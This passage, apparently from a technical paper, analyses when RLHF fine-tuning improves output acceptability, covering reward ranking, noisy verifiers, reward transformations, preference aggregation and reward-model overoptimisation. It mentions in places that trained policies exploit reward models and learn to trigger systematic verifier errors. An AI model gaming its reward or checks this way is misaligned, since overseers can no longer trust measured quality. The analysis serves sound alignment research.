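Gans's choice between showing an output and discarding it is a good test case, because it gives V a concrete origin. Let the cost c of showing an unacceptable output be 2 and the cost d of discarding an output be 0.3, so that

V(q) = max{3q − 2, −0.3}.

The system shows an output when its acceptability exceeds about 0.567. For the three outputs this gives:

| Acceptability | Value if shown | Better action | V | Base probability | Probability at λ = 0.2 |
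|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | show | 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.815 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | show | −0.2 | 0.490 | 0.182 |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | discard | −0.3 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

The system shows the middle output at an expected loss, because discarding it would cost more. Before training, welfare is

0.49 × 0.7 − 0.49 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.239.

After training it is about 0.534. It keeps rising with stronger optimisation, reaching 0.657 at λ = 0.1 and approaching 0.7 as λ goes to zero.

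The step formula shows that almost the whole gain comes from the additional outputs at 0.9. Going from an acceptability of 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to V, and the share of outputs that reach 0.6 rises by 0.017, so this step contributes about 0.002. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.9, and the share that reach 0.9 rises by 0.325, so this step contributes 0.293.

An operator who knows the shares but not V can still use the formula to bound the gain. The gain is the sum of the rises in the shares, each weighted by a step in V, and these steps add up to the difference in value between the best and worst outputs. That difference is 1 here, so the gain must lie between the smallest rise, 0.017, and the largest, 0.325. Where it falls in this range depends on which improvements the operator values most.

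Harsher penalties can remove the gain from training but cannot turn it into a loss. If the penalty for an unacceptable output is 12 or more, showing even the output at 0.9 is no better than discarding it. The system then discards everything, and welfare is −0.3 with either generator.

Training also makes the option to discard less valuable. A system that had to show every output would have welfare of 3E[q] − 2, which is 0.229 before training and 0.532 after. The option therefore adds 0.010 to welfare before training and about 0.001 after. With these payoffs, a shift to a dominating distribution never makes the option more valuable on average, because its benefit for each output, max{0, c − d − q(1 + c)}, never rises with acceptability.

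### Which decisions give a nondecreasing V

An operator with more than two options has a V of the same general kind. Let u(a, 1) be the payoff from action a when the output is acceptable and u(a, 0) the payoff when it is not. If the operator always takes the best action,

V(q) = max over a of [q × u(a, 1) + (1 − q) × u(a, 0)].

For each action, the expression in brackets is a straight line in q. V equals the highest of these lines at each q, so it is convex, which is Gans's Lemma 1. But a convex function can fall before it rises, as value does in the pneumonia example, and Theorem 4 does not apply in that case.

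With finitely many actions, there is a simple test. *V is nondecreasing exactly when some action that is best at q = 0 pays at least as much for an acceptable output as for an unacceptable one.*

Each action's line has slope u(a, 1) − u(a, 0). Just to the right of q = 0, V follows the line with the largest slope among those that are highest at q = 0. If that slope is zero or positive, V starts out flat or rising and cannot fall later, because a convex function's slope never decreases. If the slope is negative, V falls at once. The test can fail with infinitely many actions, because V may immediately leave the line that is highest at q = 0 and follow a succession of others.

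The choice between showing and discarding an output passes because, when the output is certain to be unacceptable, the best action is normally to discard it, which costs the same whether the output was good or bad. A refusal or retry with a fixed cost is usually enough to pass for the same reason. Sending doubtful outputs to a human reviewer who releases the acceptable ones and blocks the rest is also usually enough, since the operator then earns more when the output is acceptable.

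Gans remarks that many other deployment objectives, including thresholds, routing and best-of-n selection, also have values that never fall as acceptability rises. This is plausible for the usual payoffs, but the operator choosing well does not guarantee it. Some nondecreasing V also cannot come from such a choice. For example, a regulator or a contract might impose a rule that outputs with acceptability below 0.9 are worthless. This rule makes V jump at 0.9, but a V that comes from the operator's choice is the highest of several straight lines, which cannot jump. Theorem 4 covers V with such jumps too.

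A *red-teamer*, someone whose job is to find a model's failures, does not pass the test. Suppose a red-teamer earns 1 for each unacceptable output found, pays 0.3 to investigate an output, and can skip an output for a payoff of 0. Investigating then has a payoff of 0.7 if the output is unacceptable and −0.3 if it is acceptable. The test fails because investigating is the only best action at q = 0 and has a lower payoff when the output is acceptable. The value of an output to the red-teamer is max{0.7 − q, 0}, which never rises as q increases. In the three-output example, the average value falls from 0.055 to 0.019 after training. Dominance guarantees that this average cannot rise, since the negative of a nonincreasing function is nondecreasing. A developer would probably welcome the red-teamer's loss, because it reflects fewer failures to find. Whether welfare rises therefore depends on whose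 payoffs V describes.

An objective that fails the test can still increase. Suppose a contractor has to label each output as acceptable or unacceptable and earns 1 for a correct label. The value of an output is then the larger of q and 1 − q, which is high when either label is clearly right and lowest at q = 0.5. In the three-output example, its average rises from 0.747 to 0.845, because most of the probability lies above 0.5, where this V is increasing. But suppose a prompt has two equally likely outputs with acceptabilities 0.1 and 0.5. At λ = 0.2, training moves most of the probability to the second output, which is harder to label, and the contractor's average falls from 0.70 to 0.55. Only the values of V at acceptabilities that occur affect the average, so an operator whose V decreases over some range should check whether any outputs lie in that range.

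### Objectives that are not averages of V

Many quantities an operator might care about, such as quantiles, depend on the whole distribution of outputs and are not averages of any V. Under dominance no quantile can fall, and in the three-output example the median rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

The average acceptability of the worst outputs cannot fall either. For the worst 10 per cent, it rises from 0.56 under the base generator to 0.595 after training at λ = 0.2. For the worst 1 per cent, it rises from 0.40 to 0.545. This average, known in finance as *conditional value at risk*, is one of the spectral risk measures, which Chittepu and colleagues use to put more weight on the most harmful outputs. These measures are weighted averages of quantiles with nonnegative weights, so they cannot get worse if no quantile gets worse.

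This prevents the worst cases from getting worse but does not guarantee that they improve. If 5 per cent of prompts have only outputs at 0.1 and all outputs for the other prompts are above 0.1, the average of the worst 5 per cent stays at 0.1 however strong the optimisation.

An operator who dislikes unpredictability may or may not gain, depending on how they measure unpredictability. One measure is the *semideviation*, the average amount by which outputs' acceptability falls below its mean m, counting outputs above the mean as zero. The mean minus the semideviation equals the average of min(Q, m), which is each output's acceptability Q capped at m. Dominance raises both the acceptability of outputs and the cap, so this average cannot fall. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, show that objectives of this kind are consistent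 with stochastic dominance when the weight on the semideviation is at most one.

The standard deviation does not have this property, because it also penalises outputs for being unusually good. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of the base generator's outputs are certain to be acceptable and the rest have a 0.5 probability of being acceptable. The score, defined as the mean minus the standard deviation, is 0.455. At λ of about 0.21, 10 per cent of outputs are certain to be acceptable. The mean rises from 0.505 to 0.55, but the standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.15, so the score falls to 0.40 even though nobody receives a less acceptable distribution of outputs. If the semideviation is used instead, the score rises slightly, from 0.500 to 0.505.

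Dominance also carries over to the best of several draws. If an operator draws n outputs to a prompt independently, the chance that at least one reaches a threshold t is

1 − (1 − P(Q ≥ t))ⁿ,

which rises with P(Q ≥ t). The acceptability of the best draw therefore has a dominating distribution too. In the three-output example, the expected best of three rises from 0.860 to 0.898. This gain of 0.038 is much smaller than the gain of 0.101 for a single draw, because three draws from the base generator usually include the best output already.

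The highest acceptability among n draws differs from the chance that a user will accept at least one of them. In the earlier sorting-function example, a correct Python function has acceptability 0.75. If the remaining quarter of users accept only JavaScript, a correct JavaScript function has acceptability 0.25. Suppose the base generator produces Python three quarters of the time and JavaScript otherwise, and the system shows each user two independent draws.

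| | Base generator | Trained at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs in Python | 0.750 | 0.973 |
| Chance that a single output suits the user | 0.625 | 0.737 |
| Expected higher acceptability of two outputs | 0.719 | 0.750 |
| Chance that at least one of two outputs suits the user | 0.813 | 0.763 |

Training raises the expected acceptability of a single output and of the more acceptable of two outputs, as dominance implies. But it lowers the chance that a user can use at least one of the two, because both are now almost always in the same language, and someone who could not use the first Python function cannot use the second either. Acceptability is scored for each output separately and averaged over what users might want, so it does not measure whether two outputs would satisfy the same people.

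When each user gets a single output, the same average includes a loss for some users. The quarter of users who want JavaScript had a 25 per cent chance of getting it from the base generator, but less than 3 per cent after training. Theorem 4 rules out losses for any group of prompts, but it doesn't rule out this one because these users send the same prompt as everybody else.

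## What the reward model has to get right

Gans calls a reward "cardinally aligned" if it equals acceptability. Scores fitted to comparisons don't meet this condition, but the proof of Theorem 4 needs only multipliers that rise with acceptability. Any reward that correctly ranks the outputs for each prompt produces such multipliers.

### Ranking the outputs to each prompt

Suppose the reward has the form r(x, z) = fₓ(q(x, z)), where fₓ is a nondecreasing function that can differ from prompt to prompt. The multiplier is then exp(fₓ(q)/λ), which never falls as q rises, so the trained generator dominates the base generator on every prompt and over any fixed mix of prompts. Such a reward is *ordinally aligned*. Log odds of acceptance, marks out of ten and a pass mark can all qualify. Equally acceptable outputs can even have different rewards, as long as no output scores higher than a more acceptable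 output to the same prompt.

The function can differ between prompts because training never moves probability from one prompt to another. For the same reason, a reward model's accuracy over a pooled set of outputs can be misleading. Consider two reward models and two prompts, one easy and one hard, each with two outputs:

| Output | Acceptability | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
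| Easy prompt, better output | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| Easy prompt, worse output | 0.8 | 0 | 10 |
| Hard prompt, better output | 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Hard prompt, worse output | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |

Over all four outputs, the correlation between score and acceptability is −0.76 for model 1 and 0.94 for model 2. Yet training on model 1 improves the answers to both prompts, and training on model 2 makes both worse.

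### When the ranking contains errors

Real reward models rank some pairs wrongly. For a single prompt, the share of outputs at or above a threshold t does not fall exactly when their average multiplier is at least the overall average:

**E[exp(r/λ) | q ≥ t] ≥ E[exp(r/λ)],**

with both averages taken under the base generator. Dominance holds on the prompt exactly when this is true for every t that some output reaches. (Over a mix of prompts, dominance can survive a failure on one prompt if gains on others outweigh it at every threshold.)

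Dominance holds if the average of exp(r/λ) among outputs with acceptability q never falls as q rises, but it can also hold otherwise. For example, a model might produce three equally likely outputs with acceptabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and rewards 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The reward model ranks the top two in the wrong order. At λ = 0.2, the multipliers exp(r/λ) are about 1.6, 20.1 and 12.2, with an average of 11.3. The best output's multiplier is still above the average, so its probability rises from 0.333 to 0.359 and dominance holds. At λ = 0.1, the multipliers are about 2.7, 403 and 148, with an average of 185. The best output's probability falls to 0.268, and an operator who needs an acceptability of 0.9 is worse off than before training.

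So the same reward can pass the test under weak optimisation and fail it under strong optimisation. In this example, the change comes at a λ of about 0.15. If the ranking is perfect, the reward passes however strong the optimisation is.

The condition ensures that fine-tuning does not lower the expected value of any nondecreasing V. For a particular V, it is enough that V(q) and exp(r/λ) have nonnegative covariance under the base generator, which is a weaker condition. In the example, mean acceptability rises from 0.567 under the base generator to 0.678 at λ = 0.1.

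### Errors unrelated to acceptability

Gans writes a flawed reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where s is a feature that the preference data reward but that has no intrinsic connection with acceptability. His Proposition 6 shows that the average multiplier for outputs with acceptability q is then exp(αq/λ) times m(q), where m(q) is the average of exp((1 − α)s/λ) among those outputs. If s is independent of q within the prompt, m(q) is the same at every q and cancels. If α is also above zero, the distribution of acceptability after training is exactly what an error-free reward would give at a penalty of λ/α. Independent error therefore does not harm the direction of training, although error that varies with acceptability can, as the next section discusses.

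Independent error still makes the reward overstate the improvement. Suppose each of the three levels of acceptability in the earlier three-output example contains a very large number of outputs, and the reward is q plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.2. At λ = 0.2, mean acceptability rises from 0.743 to 0.844, as it did without error. But training also favours outputs whose reward is too high by chance, so the average error rises from 0 to 0.2²/0.2, or 0.2. The average reward therefore rises by 0.301, of which only about a third is real improvement.

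The divergence also rises. The shift towards lucky errors adds 0.2²/(2 × 0.2²), or 0.5, to the 0.229 that the shift in acceptability requires, for a total of 0.729. An accurate reward could have put all the probability on outputs at 0.9 with a smaller divergence of 0.713.

The cancellation also requires the average of exp(error/λ) to be finite, which it always is for normally distributed errors. If extreme errors are common enough to make the average infinite, the tilted distribution can't be normalised. A real model has finitely many outputs, so its averages are finite, but a few outputs with extreme errors could still take most of the probability.

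### Verifiers that mark answers right or wrong

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that gives an answer 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. Count a correct answer as having acceptability 1 and an incorrect one 0. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that pass and FPR the share of incorrect answers that pass. The average multiplier of correct answers exceeds that of incorrect answers by

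(TPR − FPR) × (exp(1/λ) − 1),

so the exact condition reduces to TPR ≥ FPR, whatever the value of λ. The difference J = TPR − FPR is known as Youden's index.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find the same boundary for GRPO, a training method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. They model the verifier's errors as random, with rates that depend only on whether the answer is correct, and leave out the KL penalty. In this model, the share of incorrect answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive and grows until they dominate if J is negative. They also trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python with synthetic noise in the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

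In this model, noise mostly affects the speed of training. With a perfect verifier, the share of incorrect answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. The rate is still 1/t², but with a larger constant, if the verifier's only errors are accepting incorrect answers, and it drops to 1/t if the verifier sometimes rejects correct ones. Such rejections are especially common in mathematics, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), because rigid matching rules miss valid answers written in an unexpected form.

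A verifier that makes the same mistake about the same answer every time also limits how accurate the generator can become. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the tilt can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most 4, so a generator that is right half the time can reach at most 80 per cent. Incorrect answers that pass earn the same reward as correct ones, so stronger optimisation cannot separate them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) also distinguishes systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger, from random ones, which it cannot. Incomplete unit tests make systematic errors, so the random-error model is probably too optimistic for code.

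### What the scale of the reward still decides

If a reward ranks outputs correctly, so does every increasing transformation of it, and training on any of these rewards improves on the base generator. Without a KL penalty, they also have the same optimal generators, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes, because an optimal generator puts all its probability on the best outputs. When the penalty's weight λ is above zero, two of these rewards can have different optimal generators, and neither generator need dominate the other.

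The earlier example had three equally likely outputs at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. One transformation multiplies their probabilities in the ratio 1 : 4 : 4, which mainly makes the worst output less likely. Another uses the ratio 1 : 1 : 3, which makes only the best output more likely.

| | Base generator | Ratio 1 : 4 : 4 | Ratio 1 : 1 : 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at 0.6 or above | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.800 |
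| Share at 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.600 |
| Mean acceptability | 0.567 | 0.689 | 0.700 |
| KL divergence from π0 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.148 |

An operator who can use anything at 0.6 or above prefers the generator in the middle column, and an operator who needs 0.9 prefers the generator in the right column.

An operator who knows V and q should use V(q) as the reward. The tilt then maximises average V minus the penalty, so no generator with equal or lower average divergence has higher welfare. Without knowing V, nobody can pick a transformation that is best for every operator.

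The reward's scale also determines how far training moves the generator on each prompt. Suppose the acceptabilities of outputs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 on one prompt, and between 0.90 and 0.91 on another. If the reward is an output's rank, from 0 to 1, among the base outputs to the same prompt, then at λ = 0.2 training moves the generator by a divergence of 0.65 on both prompts. Mean acceptability rises by 0.245 on the first prompt and by 0.003 on the second. If the reward is acceptability itself, the divergences are 0.48 on the first prompt and 0.0001 on the second, and mean acceptability on the first rises by 0.215. Across the two prompts, this reward produces about 86 per cent of the gain that the rank reward does, with 37 per cent of the divergence. But it requires scores that mean the same thing on every prompt, and comparisons between outputs to the same prompt cannot provide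 them.

### Experiments with transformed rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what they want the trained generator to produce, which is what the base generator would produce if one kept only good outputs. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each output's probability by its chance of being good. The tilt does this at λ = 1 if the reward is the logarithm of that chance. In Gans's terms, the reward would be log q, another increasing function of acceptability.

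Because comparisons do not reveal q, they call an output good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference output. Under the log-odds model the chance of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns log odds into a probability and r_ref is the reference output's score. The transformed reward is therefore

log σ(r − r_ref).

The transformed score grows almost in line with r well below the reference and flattens out above it. Suppose one output beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. At λ = 1, fine-tuning on raw scores multiplies the odds in favour of the slightly better output by about 10, which is a large shift for a difference that the reward model probably cannot measure. With transformed scores, the factor is about 1.01.

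They tested this on dialogues Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless models, with a 220-million-parameter reward model and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. The reference was a stock refusal for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the base generator's answers to the same prompt. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every level of divergence, whether the judge was a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model. At similar divergence, it also produced fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with very high ones.

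Two further runs fit the theory well. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, because a constant for each prompt cancels in the tilt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero on every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary on each prompt, so the reward flattened out at a different level of quality for each one.

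When an output must satisfy several properties, transforming the scores before adding them can also correct the ranking. Suppose one output beats the reference with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, and another with 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores are log odds, which add up to the same total for both outputs, so training on their sum treats the outputs alike. If the two judgments are independent, the chance of being good on both counts is 0.81 for the first output and 0.45 for the second, and adding the transformed scores ranks them correctly. So two rewards can each be ordinally aligned with their own property while their sum is not aligned with having both. Wang and colleagues found that the transformed sum also did better in best-of-n with up to 191 draws. Best-of-n uses only the order of scores, so this gain must come from a better ranking.

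Balashankar and colleagues remove the arbitrary scale by using ranks. Their *calibrated reward* is an output's rank among the base generator's outputs to the same prompt, with ties counting half. It stays the same under any increasing transformation of the original scores. When no single output has much probability, it is also uniformly distributed on every prompt, so training produces the same divergence on each. They estimated ranks from 100 draws per prompt. By a standard statistical bound, all the estimates for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ranks with 95 per cent probability. When they plotted a reward model's scores against ranks for ten prompts, the relationship differed between prompts.

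They trained PaLM 2 models on the same kind of dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. At a given divergence, using ranks as the reward gave higher win rates than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about equal win rates on summaries. For a system that shows the best of four draws, the exponential of ten times the rank worked better, raising win rates by up to 3 per cent on helpfulness and 8 per cent on summaries. A transformation that concentrates on low ranks suited a system that an attacker can query repeatedly. The judge was a larger PaLM 2 model that agreed with human labels about 77 per cent of the time, so small differences should be read with some caution.

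*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) later supported this general shape. It compared a range of S-shaped transformations and found that bounded rewards that rise quickly and then level off work best, and that centred versions beat uncentred ones. When the reward rose slowly and then abruptly, the policy did poorly at first and later exploited the reward model. These results are consistent with the claim that every increasing transformation of a correct ranking is safe. Flattening probably helps because reward models rank outputs less reliably at the top, where raw scores reinforce outputs most strongly.

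### Whether comparisons recover the ranking

The argument so far requires the reward model to rank outputs by acceptability, but its training data usually record which of two outputs a person preferred. Whether training on these preferences produces the right ranking depends on how people choose.

Suppose a judge decides whether each of two outputs is acceptable, picks the acceptable one if there is exactly one, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the two decisions are independent, z beats z′ with probability

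q(1 − q′) + ½[qq′ + (1 − q)(1 − q′)] = ½ + ½(q − q′).

The more acceptable output wins more often, so enough comparisons recover the ranking. This may take many comparisons, because an output with acceptability 0.9 beats one with 0.6 only 65 per cent of the time. Whether a judge accepts z need not be independent of whether the judge accepts z′, because the chance that the judge accepts only z, minus the chance that the judge accepts only z′, always equals q − q′. The judges don't have to agree either. The win rate is linear in each judge's probabilities, so averaging over judges gives the same formula with average acceptabilities.

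The usual fitting procedure, the *Bradley–Terry model*, assumes a different formula for win rates, but its ranking is still correct if both outputs in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains that the fitted scores then rank outputs by *Borda score*, the share of comparisons an output wins. For the judges just described, an output's average win rate is ½ plus half the difference between its acceptability and its opponents' average acceptability, so the Borda order is the order of acceptability.

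Judges who can always say which output they prefer may produce a different order. Suppose 60 per cent of judges would accept output A with probability 0.7 and output B with probability 0.6, and the other 40 per cent would accept them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9. Each judge picks the output that they are likelier to accept. A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, but its mean acceptability is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50,

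while that of B is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The majority slightly prefers A and the minority strongly prefers B, but counting choices ignores this difference in strength. The fitted score for A is therefore higher than the score for B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the base generator produces both outputs equally often, training at λ = 0.2 raises the probability of A to 0.88 and lowers mean acceptability from 0.61 to 0.53. Theorem 4's conclusion fails here even with unlimited data and judges who all answer honestly and consistently.

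Asking the same judges whether they accepted each output would have given the right ranking. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on yes-or-no labels with the usual loss learns the log odds of a yes, which increase with acceptability. The labels must still come from people who resemble the users, and yes-or-no labels can have the inconsistency that led Ziegler and colleagues to ask for comparisons.

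### How much disagreement can cost

Gölz and colleagues ask how large the loss can get. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output. This utility can represent the probability that the user would accept the output, in which case the average across users is the output's acceptability. A user prefers z to z′ with probability σ(β(u(z) − u(z′))), where β measures how closely choices follow utilities. Users choose almost at random when β is near zero and almost always pick the output they like better when β is large.

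A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any generator within the allowed divergence could achieve, divided by the average utility of the generator the method produces. It refers to the worst case over all populations of users, with unlimited data. If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

**(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)).**

For RLHF with no limit on divergence, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of this expression and a lower bound that approaches β as β grows.

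| β | Chance of picking an output that is better by 0.2 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF, no divergence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss arises because σ flattens out. A user who cares ten times as much about a difference is less than ten times as far from an even choice, so strong preferences count for too little. To prove the lower bound, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a minority cares a lot about one output and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. With β = 5, for example, 19.9 per cent of users could have utility 1 for output a and 0 for everything else, while the rest have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for everything else. Output a then has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, but every pair of outputs splits the population evenly, so the comparisons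 don't reveal which output is a.

Less consistent judges can therefore be more informative. If the judges of A and B above chose according to this model with β = 10, A would win 44 per cent of comparisons, so the ranking would be right. A wins most comparisons only when β exceeds about 16.

A limit on divergence from the base generator makes RLHF's worst case much worse, with a distortion that can grow exponentially in β. The cause is a mismatch between the outputs that people compare and those that the generator produces. Suppose β = 5 and there are three outputs. For 97 per cent of people, a has a utility of 0.2, b has 0 and c has 1. The other 3 per cent give b a utility of 1 and the other two outputs 0. The average utility is 0.194 for a and 0.03 for b, and a beats b in 71 per cent of their comparisons. But b beats c slightly more often than a does, 3.6 per cent of the time against 3.2,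 because the few people who value b nearly always choose it over c. If 99 per cent of the outputs in the comparison data are c, the comparisons with c determine the fit, and b gets a higher score than a. A base generator that produces a and b equally often and almost never c will then move towards b as optimisation gets stronger. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared outputs come from the base generator, which would remove this mismatch.

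*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) looks for a generator that no other generator within the allowed divergence would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. It does not fit scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee for every base generator and every limit on divergence. That guarantee is weaker than Theorem 4's because it compares average utility with the best attainable and allows it to fall below the base generator's. In the example where judges always pick what they are likelier to accept, NLHF also favours A, since 60 per cent of judges do.

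These are worst cases, and researchers disagree about how relevant they are to RLHF in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the loss function as an implicit voting rule that brings the known faults of voting rules into training. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), however, lists a reply to Gölz and colleagues subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

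Part of the loss disappears if the system has some information about its users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns from one comparison per user and can serve different distributions of outputs to different, possibly overlapping groups. With more data, its distortion within every group approaches the best possible guarantee for a whole population, and its distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favourite output that the divergence limit allows. With human ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, its average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. In the example of A and B, a system that could tell the two groups of judges apart would give each group its favourite and reach a mean acceptability of 0.78, which is higher than B alone achieves.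 Comparisons would be enough for this, because everyone within a group ranks the outputs the same way. If nothing observable distinguishes the groups, the worst-case bound for a single population applies again.

A developer could also ask people how strongly they feel, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. One family of these rules ignores how strongly people feel and uses only which option each person prefers on each question. It includes *random dictatorship*, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. For A and B, random dictatorship produces A 60 per cent of the time and has a mean acceptability of 0.588, slightly below the 0.61 of a base generator that produces A and B equally often.

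## When the reward also pays for something other than acceptability

Errors unrelated to acceptability weaken fine-tuning without changing its direction. Features that judges like for their own sake can do more harm. If judges tend to prefer longer answers, or answers that agree with them, a reward model fitted to their choices gives higher scores for length or agreement. Training then makes these features more common, even when the outputs are no more acceptable.

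### What the second feature adds to the tilt

Gans's flawed reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is acceptability, α is its weight and s is the unwanted feature. The feature contributes the factor m(q), the average of exp((1 − α)s/λ) among base outputs with acceptability q. If unacceptable outputs tend to have more of the feature, m(q) is larger at low q and counteracts exp(αq/λ), the factor that favours acceptable outputs. Both factors grow more extreme as λ falls, so the balance between them can change with the strength of optimisation.

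It isn't enough for s and q to be uncorrelated. Suppose that s is normally distributed among the outputs at each level of acceptability, with mean μ and variance v. Then

log m(q) = (1 − α)μ/λ + (1 − α)²v/(2λ²).

Because the variance term grows with 1/λ², it eventually outweighs the others. Let α be 0.6, and let s have the same mean everywhere but a standard deviation of 0.1 among outputs with acceptability 0.9 and 0.4 among outputs with acceptability 0.4. Training then changes the log odds of the better outputs against the worse ones by

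0.3/λ − 0.012/λ².

At λ = 0.08, this multiplies the odds by 6.5. At λ = 0.04 the two terms cancel, and stronger optimisation makes the worse outputs more likely relative to the better ones. The worse outputs have a lower average reward, but their rewards vary more, so they supply most of the highest rewards.

### Three outputs with a flawed reward

Gans's illustration uses the three outputs from the earlier examples, with acceptabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and base probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. He sets s to 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 and α to 0.6, which gives rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The least acceptable output has the highest reward, by 0.02.

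On the base generator's outputs the reward looks good. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, because the worst output is rare and the reward ranks the two common ones correctly. Gans shows that mean acceptability still falls to 0.4 in the limit as λ goes to zero. The tilt at intermediate strengths is as follows:

| λ | Output at 0.9 | Output at 0.6 | Output at 0.4 | Mean acceptability | Mean reward |
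|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base generator | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 1 | 0.523 | 0.455 | 0.022 | 0.753 | 0.557 |
| 0.2 | 0.649 | 0.322 | 0.029 | 0.789 | 0.575 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.824 | 0.594 |
| 0.035 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.862 | 0.619 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | below 0.001 | 0.232 | 0.784 | 0.625 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | below 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.555 | 0.634 |
| limit as λ goes to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.640 |

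Mean acceptability peaks near λ = 0.035 and drops below its starting value when λ is less than about 0.0083. When acceptability itself was the reward, the mean rose all the way to 0.9.

The reversal happens because training changes which comparisons matter. As λ falls, mean acceptability rises or falls according to the sign of the covariance between q and r under the current generator. At first this covariance comes mostly from the best and middle outputs, which the reward ranks correctly. By λ = 0.035 the generator almost never produces the middle output, so the covariance comes mostly from the best and worst outputs, which the reward ranks in the wrong order. At λ = 0.01 the correlation between reward and acceptability is almost exactly −1. A developer would not detect this by checking the reward model only on the base generator's outputs, or by tracking the mean reward, which rises at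 every step.

The worst output has the largest multiplier at every λ, so it always gains probability, and the share of outputs with acceptability of at least 0.6 always falls. That share drops from 0.98 to 0.962 at λ = 0.1 and to 0.934 at the λ where mean acceptability is highest. An operator who can use any output at or above 0.6 is therefore worse off at every strength of training, even though mean acceptability rises over most of the range. First-order stochastic dominance never holds, so no choice of λ restores the guarantee of Theorem 4 for every nondecreasing V.

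Other operators can tolerate much more. An operator who needs an acceptability of 0.9 gains until λ falls to about 0.0062, well past the point where the mean has returned to its starting value. Without knowing V, nobody can say at what strength this reward becomes harmful.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To trace such a curve for a real model, researchers must measure true quality at many strengths of optimisation, which is expensive with human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

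The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial generator, its change from the starting level was close to

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000. (The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small changes.)

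The formulas also show how much of the gain is lost by optimising past the peak. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. At double the peak's divergence, the generator still has 83 per cent of the maximum gain. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. So a moderate overshoot loses fairly little of the gain, at least on average.

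Independent normal noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the gold scores were normal and the proxy equalled the gold score plus such noise, the expected gold score would rise linearly with the proxy score, with a slope equal to the variance of the gold score divided by the variance of the proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that the fall means that either the noise has some other distribution or the proxy has a different kind of fault.

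More data and larger proxies both helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same divergence.

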